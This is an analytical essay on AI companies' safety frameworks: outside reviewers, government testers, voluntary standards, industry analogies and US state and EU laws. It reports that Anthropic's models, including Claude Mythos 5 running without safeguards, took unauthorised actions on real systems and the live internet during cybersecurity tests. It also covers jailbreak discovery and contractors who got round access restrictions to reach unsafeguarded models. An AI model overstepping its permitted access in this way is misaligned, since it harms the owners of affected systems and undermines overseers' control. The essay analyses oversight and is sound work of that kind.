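A reviewer who read the full February report could have checked whether the classifiers were strong enough and still missed that they weren't running everywhere. The secret version didn't mention this gap either, because nobody working on it knew about it. A reviewer might have asked for a list of every route to the model and evidence that the safeguards covered each one, but that would have been closer to inspecting the company's systems than to reviewing its argument.

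Preparing records for an outside reviewer can reveal such gaps before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. While collecting records for METR the following month, Anthropic (2026) found a set of test transcripts that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents. These incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, but a company that has to give a reviewer complete records on weapons misuse could also discover that its own are incomplete.

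The August report also contained a dispute about a redaction. Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and used it to check part of the draft for misstatements, omissions and excessive cuts. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the text as largely faithful but criticised Anthropic for removing one incident completely. It rated that incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and said the company could have published a more abstract account.

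Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but it left out the incident, which concerned the behaviour of AI models rather than weapons. Zvi was impressed by how many failures the company had disclosed, and a little worried that the missing one might be worse than the rest.

This exchange is a small example of what an outside reviewer of redactions could do. Readers learned that something important was missing, roughly what it concerned, and that a less drastic cut seemed possible. But a company's own model is a poor substitute for an outsider. Anthropic trained this one, chose what to ask it and decided whether to publish its answer. A human reviewer with a reputation to protect could have kept pressing for the abstract version, or explained publicly why it would have been unsafe.

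### Government testers

Government institutes examine the models directly instead of relying on a company's description. Before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release in 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested its biological abilities and how well its safeguards worked. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI regulation, thought the published results revealed significant shortcomings in both.

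The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, has continued to find weaknesses. Zvi concluded from the evidence in Anthropic's August report that the institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other methods, which include paying outsiders who report them. This matters because Anthropic's February claim that it knew of no public universal jailbreak in more than six months, even if true, is reassuring only to the extent that someone has searched well.

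Government testers don't need the company's fees to survive. They can also employ people with security clearances and compare a model's answers with classified knowledge, as the National Nuclear Security Administration did for nuclear weapons. CAISI, the successor to the US institute, could in principle do the same for all four classes of weapon.

A government test doesn't replace a review of the threat model, because someone still has to examine the company's assumptions about attackers and acceptable harm.

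Testing dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, because testers usually need a version of the model without some of its safeguards. In August 2026 the British institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, running without its cybersecurity safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that incident and the earlier ones, which resulted from a mistake in another outside tester's setup. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations in response.

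The pause was reasonable because the tests had affected real computer systems. It also shows that a company can withdraw access when outsiders have the most reason to look. A rule agreed in advance could specify which tests stop after an accident, for how long, and whether work on unrelated dangers such as biology continues.

### Sharing with competitors and vetted scientists

Companies can also check one another. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so a private warning can let several of them fix the weakness before it becomes public.

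Warning other companies doesn't guarantee that the activity stops, though. Anthropic told the other affected AI companies about the life-science platform it had banned, but the operator still moved its biology requests to less restrictive models. A warning gives a competitor the chance to act, but outsiders can't see whether it did. The companies also have little reason to criticise one another in public, because each has weaknesses that the others know about.

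Biologists have come closer to putting secret material under independent control. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues, who had used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer. The software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many of the redesigned versions. The researchers told the software's makers confidentially and worked with them to improve it before publishing.

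Other scientists needed the data to check the result and to test new screening software, but it could also have helped someone evade the screening. The team therefore deposited the hazardous material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that sorts it into tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants have to say who they are and what they want it for, and experts decide whether to grant access. IBBIS can also release material more widely once it is no longer hazardous.

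This solves the problem of selective sharing, which no one managed to solve in the H5N1 dispute. It also differs from Anthropic's review rules in who controls access. A scientist who doubts the paper can apply to IBBIS without being chosen by its authors. An AI company could deposit its detailed threat model with a similar body, so that qualified critics could ask to read it even if the company would not have invited them.

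The comparison has limits. The paper's data describe a fixed experiment, while a company's threat model changes with each generation of models, so the archive would need regular updates. A detailed threat model also contains commercial secrets, which a company might be unwilling to leave with someone else. Finally, the software makers had already improved their screening when the paper came out, whereas gaps in a model's safeguards may still be open, so the archive would need stricter rules for information about them.

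### How much a verdict is worth

The most obvious objection to Anthropic's system is that the company picks its reviewers, though its policy restricts whom it can pick. Reviewers must have expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities and incentives to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The in­dividual reviewers and their managers also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company.

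The rule on income is weaker. Anthropic says reviewers should not depend "entirely" on it and similar companies for revenue, reputation and success. An organisation that earned nine-tenths of its income from AI companies would meet that standard, but might still hesitate to write something that would lose it the next contract. The Trust's approval helps, but it comes after Anthropic has chosen the reviewer.

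Suppose, for illustration, that one risk report in five contains a serious error in its secret parts, and that a good reviewer finds and reports 70 per cent of these errors and never raises a false alarm. If that reviewer approves a report, the chance that it contains a serious error falls from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the reviewer finds as many errors but keeps quiet about half of them to preserve access, the chance falls only to about 14 per cent.

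A second reviewer as good as the first would bring it down to about 2 per cent, provided the two miss different errors. If they trained in the same places, helped build the same tests and share the same assumptions, they may miss the same errors, and the second approval adds little. Anthropic's July change allows several reviewers to read different sections, which doesn't give the benefit of a second reviewer, since each section might still have only one outside reader.

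Dividing a report among reviewers can also hide a problem that crosses sections. A biologist might accept that a model is safe to offer because its safeguards work and the company says nobody can steal the weights. A security specialist might find the company's claim too optimistic without knowing how much the biologist's conclusion depends on it. At least one reviewer should see both sections.

The shortage of specialists makes outside review harder. Many of the few qualified people have already worked with the companies. Using them as reviewers weakens the independence the policy calls for, but hardly any reviewers would be left without them. Even fewer people can review classified subjects, because Anthropic can withhold from a reviewer anything the law forbids it to share. One way around the shortage is to have a specialist with ties to the company confirm facts about a pathogen, and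 an unconnected expert in risk analysis judge whether the conclusion follows from those facts.

Even when a reviewer does good work, the public has to accept a conclusion it can't check. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. Elected representatives have faced the same problem. In a follow-up letter about the cybersecurity incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered earlier questions, including whether the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. The office also asked for METR's full findings.

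Readers can check whether a reviewer described redacted passages fairly only if the company later publishes some of them, which it can do once it has closed a gap or a danger has passed. Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to publish them. A reviewer who had been right about several released passages would deserve more confidence about the ones still hidden.

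## Whether companies keep to voluntary standards

Strong safeguards at one company protect the public less if an attacker can get the same help from a competitor. Timm and colleagues found in July 2026 that the cost of getting past safeguards differed by more than a hundredfold across leading AI models. A voluntary standard could close that gap if every developer adopted it and kept to it, but each developer has financial reasons not to.

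### Why the weakest model matters so much

A company pays for all the engineering and computing power its safeguards need, and it may lose customers when a classifier blocks legitimate biology work. Everyone benefits from the lower chance of an attack, including competitors that spent nothing on safeguards. Each company is therefore tempted to leave the work to the others.

The problem is worse because attackers can choose between models. In the earlier worked example, 50 attackers would cause 2,000 expected deaths a year without safeguards. The table shows the expected deaths that remain if those attackers can choose from four equally capable models.

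| Invented safeguards | Attackers choose at random | All choose the weakest model | Each tries all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models stop 90% of attackers, the fourth stops 40% | 450 | 1,200 | About 1,420 |
| The best three improve to 99% | 315 | 1,200 | About 1,220 |
| Only the fourth improves, to 90% | 200 | 200 | About 690 |

If the attackers know which model is weakest, cutting failures at the three careful companies by 90% would prevent no deaths. Bringing the fourth company up to the others' original level would prevent 1,000 deaths. The last column assumes that an attacker's chance of success with one model doesn't depend on what happened with the others, and that no company warns the rest.

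The example also assumes that the models are equally capable. If only one of them could help with a crucial step, attackers who needed that help couldn't get it from the others, so that model's safeguards would matter however weak the others' were. A developer with a clear lead therefore can't use its competitors' weak safeguards as an excuse, at least until they catch up.

Some users switch, as the operator of the life-science platform that Anthropic banned in 2026 did, and a weapons developer could do the same.

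### What can hold a standard up

Companies still have some reasons to keep their promises. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of frontier safety frameworks, and later joined Anthropic, where he led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that he expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety, so the idea never depended on unbreakable commitments. But a company will only be embarrassed if someone outside it notices the failure, which is difficult when much of the evidence is secret.

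Employees can notice more than the public can. Anthropic's staff see fuller versions of its risk reports and can complain anonymously. A written policy also helps employees who care about a danger get cooperation from colleagues who have other priorities or doubt the danger is real.

Customers are a weaker source of pressure. A business has a direct interest in software that doesn't leak its data, but a safeguard against biological weapons mainly protects people who aren't customers. The customers most affected by it are biologists, who often want fewer of their requests blocked. Insurers could charge careless companies more, as they do with nuclear plants that get poor ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. But they have no common rating of AI safeguards.

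Fear of regulation may matter more, because a company that expects strict rules can adopt a voluntary standard to show that the rules are unnecessary or to influence what they require. Karnofsky hoped that governments with the will to act would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks did become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Fear of regulation is a weaker incentive when companies stop expecting new rules, and it can also produce standards that are just strong enough to dissuade legislators from acting.

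### How Anthropic's policy changed its safeguards

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models became harder to jailbreak than they would have been without a policy very much like its Responsible Scaling Policy. Researchers prioritized the company's classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to make the models robust.

Besides the teams that built the classifiers, Anthropic needed others to connect them to the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update those systems as the classifiers changed. Staff also had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide which customers to exempt, and get partners that offer Anthropic's models on other platforms to run the same classifiers. These jobs belonged to people with different managers and priorities, and a few uncooperative teams could have left large gaps. The policy gave everyone a common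 goal, and a senior officer met the departments regularly to coordinate the work.

Karnofsky is an insider who helped design the policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. The company might have built strong classifiers anyway to protect its reputation or prepare for regulation. But Karnofsky describes a plausible mechanism in detail and doesn't claim complete success. He remains unsure whether robustness against these particular uses deserved so much effort.

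Karnofsky is more critical of the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures for protecting model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many smaller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against sophisticated insiders. A voluntary standard can therefore shift a company's effort towards the measures it names, whether or not they are the best use of that effort.

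### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped the implied promise to pause if the company couldn't keep risk acceptable. That promise had always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would press the US government to act in that case.

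GovAI explains that Anthropic previously planned for strong future safeguards and could lower them if its competitors didn't match them. Under the new version, Anthropic starts from a lower level and strengthens its safeguards if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The new version also moved protection against states stealing model weights into the recommendations for the whole industry, though Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

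The new policy also formally allows Anthropic to justify a release partly on marginal risk, by arguing that its model adds little danger given the models already available, provided that the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the risk report. This could lead to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that the old standard would have been hard to meet. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights against states in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that it would have a similar effect. He didn't think a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade the rest of the world to act, because a company may go a long time without being able to show that a risk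 is low or convince others that it is high. After applying stricter safeguards in May 2025, Anthropic spent more than nine months looking for compelling evidence that the risk from known weapons was high, and didn't find it.

GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pause. GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, so an honest statement of its position was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which explain why the company decided to go ahead.

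But GovAI thinks that dropping the promise makes the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely. Breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny, and perhaps attention from regulators. Anthropic would probably face less of a reaction if it called the danger unacceptable in a risk report and then justified releasing the model. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken them without adding comparable reports. GovAI also thinks that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

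The two accounts differ on what would fix the underlying problem. GovAI accepts Anthropic's argument that developers face a collective action problem, and concludes that the company should campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky doesn't see the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem, or better coordination as a main purpose of these policies. He wants them to reduce risk as much as possible for a given cost to the business. On his view a policy can succeed even if competitors ignore it, but as the invented example shows, that success may achieve little when an attacker can switch to another model.

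Even without the pause, Anthropic can avoid the consequences of a threshold by changing its wording. According to The Next Web, the August 2026 risk report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to actors capable of developing novel weapons. This might have met the threshold as worded in February, although that version also required a deadlier weapon. It didn't meet the version adopted in May, which requires a model to substitute for scarce experts.

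Zvi no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects companies to find a way around a threshold when a model crosses it but is harmless, and to act as if a model has crossed it when the danger is obvious. Anthropic's precautionary restrictions on Fable 5 support the second prediction. Zvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. He would still prefer companies to keep to their thresholds even when this has some drawbacks, because committing in advance serves no purpose if a company reconsiders whenever the commitment applies.

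Under the rewritten policy, if Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between risk reports, it has to publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, alleges that the company didn't do this when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The allegation depends on whether Anthropic had "publicly deployed" the model by then, which the post infers from the system card. Failing to publish a discussion would be much less serious than releasing a model without safeguards, but outsiders could at least argue about it from public documents, which they can't do with a promise whose details are secret.

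### Promises to governments

In 2023, companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included testing for CBRN risks, sharing information about dangers and protecting unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

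The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 and Apple last with 13, although it had signed only in July 2024 and so had less than six months to show results. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with an average of 74.4 per cent compared with 40.7 for the others. Membership may have helped, but the members were also large companies that had signed early and might have scored well anyway.

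Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 per cent and 11 companies at zero. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, so companies that scored zero on protecting their weights may still have protected them. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and some had security reasons to say little. Several signatories also don't mainly develop models, so the commitment to protect weights suited them badly.

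A company can publish more evidence and still leave its protection hard to judge. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten controls on its model weights, including a rule that two people must approve any access. ai.rud.is reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the public version withholds caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have exceptions or weaknesses, but not whether the most important ones do.

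Wang and colleagues blame the design of the White House commitments for much of the uncertainty. The government created no way to monitor them and often used vague wording. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success, and suggest that companies publish a progress report six months after signing. That report should also explain what the company did differently because of its promise, because a high score may otherwise only show that the company promised to do what it was already doing.

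The commitments made at the Seoul summit in 2024 are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework. They are also stricter as written, because the signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework by November 2025. Some of the other 12 companies' frameworks were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company was keeping its other commitments.

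### Eleven months without classifiers

Companies can also break a standard without knowing it. Anthropic did so for eleven months, while about 133 million exchanges on its contractors' platforms ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, the policy was pushing the company to make its classifiers robust during the same period.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Their employers had vetted them, but Anthropic admitted that many of these firms couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat model for known weapons. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have got a job testing the model for dangerous behaviour.

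Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the messages people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from exercises in which contractors tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found a handful that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

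Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real risk, because most of the conversations were short and it expects a weapons project to need help over weeks. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same threat model as the safeguards. Anthropic has acknowledged elsewhere that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session.

The search could also have missed an attacker who had been hired as a tester, because a tester would have had a good excuse for asking dangerous questions and staff read only a sample of the testers' conversations. If staff drew the 30 conversations they read from the 378 that the model had flagged, and ten of the 378 concealed real misuse, the sample would have included none of the ten about 43 per cent of the time. Anthropic also relied on one of its own models to find the suspicious conversations, and any that the model missed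 would have gone undetected.

After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had also got round the restrictions by exploiting a flaw to obtain an access key for models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The tip concerned only the key, so it doesn't show that outsiders could have detected the missing classifiers.

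Anthropic's admission is good evidence that these failures happened, because the company had little to gain from inventing something so embarrassing. It is much weaker evidence that nothing worse happened, because Anthropic could describe only what it had found and had already had to correct its February rating.

According to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosure of its failures. Other companies may have had fewer failures, looked less carefully or chosen not to report what they found. Because the public can't tell which, a company that investigates itself and publishes the results can look less safe than one that does neither. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly to encourage other developers to check for the same gaps, but they don't have to report whether they did.

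### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry's experience suggests what happens when companies join a safety programme that nobody enforces. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies needed to regain the public's trust. In the late 1980s the main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, and required its members to take part. In its early years the programme had no outside certification and no explicit penalties for members that failed to meet the codes.

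King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the emissions of members and non-members of a voluntary industry programme. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

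In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of membership from the effect of which companies chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants they studied fell by about 4 per cent a year between 1988 and 2001, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

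However, the same two economists found in a companion study that membership reduced accidents by about 69 per cent. One likely explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its workers and makes the news, so members had good reason to follow the safety codes. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, and the harm is harder to trace to one plant.

A major attack traced to a chatbot would be a disaster for its developer and would probably bring strict regulation for the whole industry, so companies share an interest in preventing one. But such an attack is so unlikely in any one year that a careless company could go unpunished for a long time, and investigators might never learn which model the attacker used. Everyday weaknesses in safeguards are therefore more like routine pollution than like explosions.

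The trade association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The 15.9 per cent estimate mostly covers earlier years, so it can't show whether certification worked. These auditors check that a company has procedures for managing pollution, but a plant can have good procedures and still pollute heavily. An AI auditor who checked only Anthropic's procedures for running classifiers could have approved them in 2025 without discovering that a setting had turned the classifiers off on the contractors' platforms.

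### Voluntary screening by DNA suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order have an incentive problem even closer to that of AI developers. Screening costs money and delays sales, and an attacker refused by one supplier can try another. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check the ordered sequences and the customers. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world market. Suppliers outside it can charge less because they don't have to pay for screening.

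Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, tested the system by ordering fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A single fragment can't infect anyone, and no US law required the suppliers to refuse. Esvelt helped to found an organisation that offers its own screening system, so he had an interest in the result. But 36 out of 38 is too many to blame on a few careless companies outside the consortium, so many suppliers that did screen must have missed the orders.

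The test shows that some companies don't join a voluntary standard, and that the standard may not work well enough at those that do. Persuading every supplier to join would not make the standard more effective at each one. Better screening software could, but an attacker could still go to a supplier that didn't use it.

In 2024 the US government told scientists with federal funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, which would have given suppliers a commercial reason to screen without directly requiring it. An executive order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace those rules. Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is also voluntary. AI companies sell to governments too, so a similar purchasing rule could reward strong safeguards, but it wouldn't affect a developer that didn't want government customers.

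### Developers outside the standards

Open-weight models are the hardest to cover, because the voluntary standards mostly rely on safeguards that run on a developer's servers. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. If that gap also applied to weapons-related biology, safeguards on a leading closed model would delay access to a given level of help by about three months. General tests may not measure the gap in weapons-related biology well, because a developer can remove dangerous biology from the training data and leave the model's other abilities largely intact.

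A short delay can still be useful if governments and DNA suppliers use it to prepare. But it also strengthens the argument from marginal risk. If open models are nearly as capable as a company's own, the company can claim that its safeguards make little difference and that it should be free to relax them. One writer, on ai.rud.is, considers the open-weight model GLM 5.3 as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited users. He presents this as his opinion, in a discussion of hacking, and gives no test results for biology.

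Even when a closed model has strong safeguards, its abilities can still spread to open models, because other developers can train on its outputs. Anthropic has started rewriting some of the visible text that Fable 5 produces while it works, which makes the outputs less useful for training. In the company's tests, this clearly reduced how much models trained on the outputs gained in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them.

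GLM's developer, the Chinese company Zhipu, also signed the Seoul commitments, as did MiniMax and 01.AI. None of the three had published a safety framework by November 2025, but neither had five other signatories, so the failure wasn't specifically Chinese. A missing framework matters more when a company releases capable models openly, because the company can't correct a mistake afterwards. Two Chinese organisations, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety consultancy Concordia AI, published a risk management framework in July 2025 that other developers could adopt.

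The Frontier Model Forum has few ways to influence companies that don't belong to it. It can publish advice but can't require outsiders to follow it, and the most useful warnings about weaknesses go only to members. Admitting more companies would spread those warnings further, but it could also make members more reluctant to share them, because each new company could leak them.

### What competitors may agree on

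Developers could in theory avoid undercutting one another by all promising to meet the same standard, but competition law limits what they can agree to. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree on prices or on how much to sell.

Companies that agree to limit competition can break antitrust law even if their aim is safety. An American engineers' association banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, ruling that an association can't justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed with each other to delay their most capable models could face a similar objection, even if they believed the delay would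 prevent an attack.

Other forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. Companies can usually share information about jailbreaks, develop a common test or publish a technical standard, as long as they don't use the process to fix prices or shut out competitors. A shared minimum for robustness would be riskier. It could protect the public from a poorly safeguarded model, but it could also exclude a small developer that couldn't afford the required classifiers, and that developer might sue.

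Companies can also act without an agreement. Anthropic, for example, promises in its own published policy to match a competitor's better safeguard at similar cost. If several companies independently made the same promise, an improvement at one could spread to the rest. But one company would have to improve its safeguards first, and the promise gives no company a reason to do that.

Companies that want more certainty can ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer covers only the department's current intentions, and competitors or customers can still sue. It also has no effect on developers that refuse to take part.

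## Legal duties and government intervention

A law can bind companies that would never join a voluntary standard, even if lawmakers don't write a standard themselves. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework that classifiers screen every public request for help with biological weapons. If a law requires the company to publish its framework and follow it, switching off the classifiers becomes a violation. If the law also forbids misleading statements, the company can't claim that the classifiers are running when it knows they aren't. An audit requirement adds an outside check. Lawmakers can also make an industry-written standard the legal minimum for all companies.

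California and New York rely mainly on publication and on penalties for false statements, and Illinois will add audits. Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice to show that they obey its AI Act. None of these specifies what share of attacks a safeguard against weapons misuse must stop.

### What the state laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, says that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, repeats this almost word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

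The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect their model weights. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

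The three laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, as the risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One way a model can do so is by giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The definition covers much smaller attacks than the pandemics Anthropic prioritizes, and it includes radiological weapons, which Anthropic's thresholds leave out. But a company only has to describe how it approaches its thresholds, so it could probably comply by explaining why it has none for radiological weapons.

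The definition excludes information already available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A company can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to argue that an answer adds no catastrophic risk. This is stricter than Meta's approach, which counts other companies' models among the existing tools. The laws do not define "expert-level assistance", so companies still have to interpret it, as they do with "significant" help in their own thresholds.

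| | In force | Main duties | Grounds for removing text | Who can see the full version | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; summarise risk assessments for new models | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | No outside body has an explicit right | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
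| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, with a detailed framework | The same | No explicit right, though the regulator may add reporting duties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frameworks and audits from January 2028 | The same as California, plus a yearly independent audit | The same | The auditor, under security restrictions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
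| EU code, safety chapter | Legal duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; keep records; publish summaries where necessary | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | The EU's AI Office, which can request detailed records | Demands for information, access to models, recalls |

### Who may read what the company removes

A company that redacts a document under the state laws must keep the full text for five years and describe, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, what kind of material it removed and why. In its policy, Anthropic only "aims" to give a reason. A bare heading such as "Appendix redacted" would probably not be enough in a document that these laws require, because the company could usually disclose whether the appendix concerned biology without helping an attacker.

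But the company decides what to redact, and it can cite trade secrets as well as public safety. SB 53 does not explicitly give officials the right to read the unredacted version, even if they suspect that a company has cited security to hide an embarrassing assumption.

New York's original RAISE Act would have let the attorney general read a company's full safety protocol and the public read a redacted version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers dropped this when they brought the act into line with California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks, which could restore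 some of the access the state gave up.

The Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit reports either, as DLA Piper (2026) points out. But it exempts any that the state possesses from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one.

Officials can also learn about hidden problems from employees. California and Illinois protect staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they tell the attorney general about a substantial danger or a violation. New York's act has no such protection. Late changes to California's SB 53 removed contractors from these protections, according to an analysis for the state legislature. The law would therefore not have protected a contractor who had noticed that Anthropic's biological classifiers weren't running on the rating platforms.

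Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. But they must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years and give them to the AI Office on request. The public might therefore see less in the EU than in California, although the regulator can see far more.

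### A voluntary code with legal weight

The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Those companies have legal duties whether or not they sign the code. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that they may demonstrate compliance in some other way. A company that doesn't follow the code has to persuade the regulator that its own methods are good enough.

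The code also comes close to specifying a common attacker, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for power plants. It defines "non-state external threats" as operations by the equivalent of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. The definition is public, and it doesn't help a thief find a weakness. It is useful for judging the security of model weights, but it doesn't describe a novice or a team of biologists trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

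Other governments can use such a code in their own laws. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would count certain developers as compliant if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. Those developers would not have to meet two sets of rules, but any weakness in the EU's requirements would also apply in Illinois.

### Applying the laws to a known failure

Under the state laws, a company must report a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition requires actual harm. Even stolen model weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. Missing safeguards that nobody is known to have exploited, such as Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers on its contractors' platforms, would not qualify. The EU code is stricter on theft. It requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights, within five days even if nobody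 is hurt.

The duty to follow one's own framework might have applied to the missing classifiers, depending on whether Anthropic's framework promised them on those platforms. A false-statement case would be harder because, although Anthropic later had to correct its February risk rating, the laws exempt statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption protects honest mistakes, but it also gives a company less reason to look for its own failures, unless a court would find its ignorance unreasonable.

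The duty to follow a framework has a similar weakness, because a company can easily comply if its framework promises little. The "may consider" wording that SaferAI found in many frameworks is hard to violate. California's law also lets a company lower its standards if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

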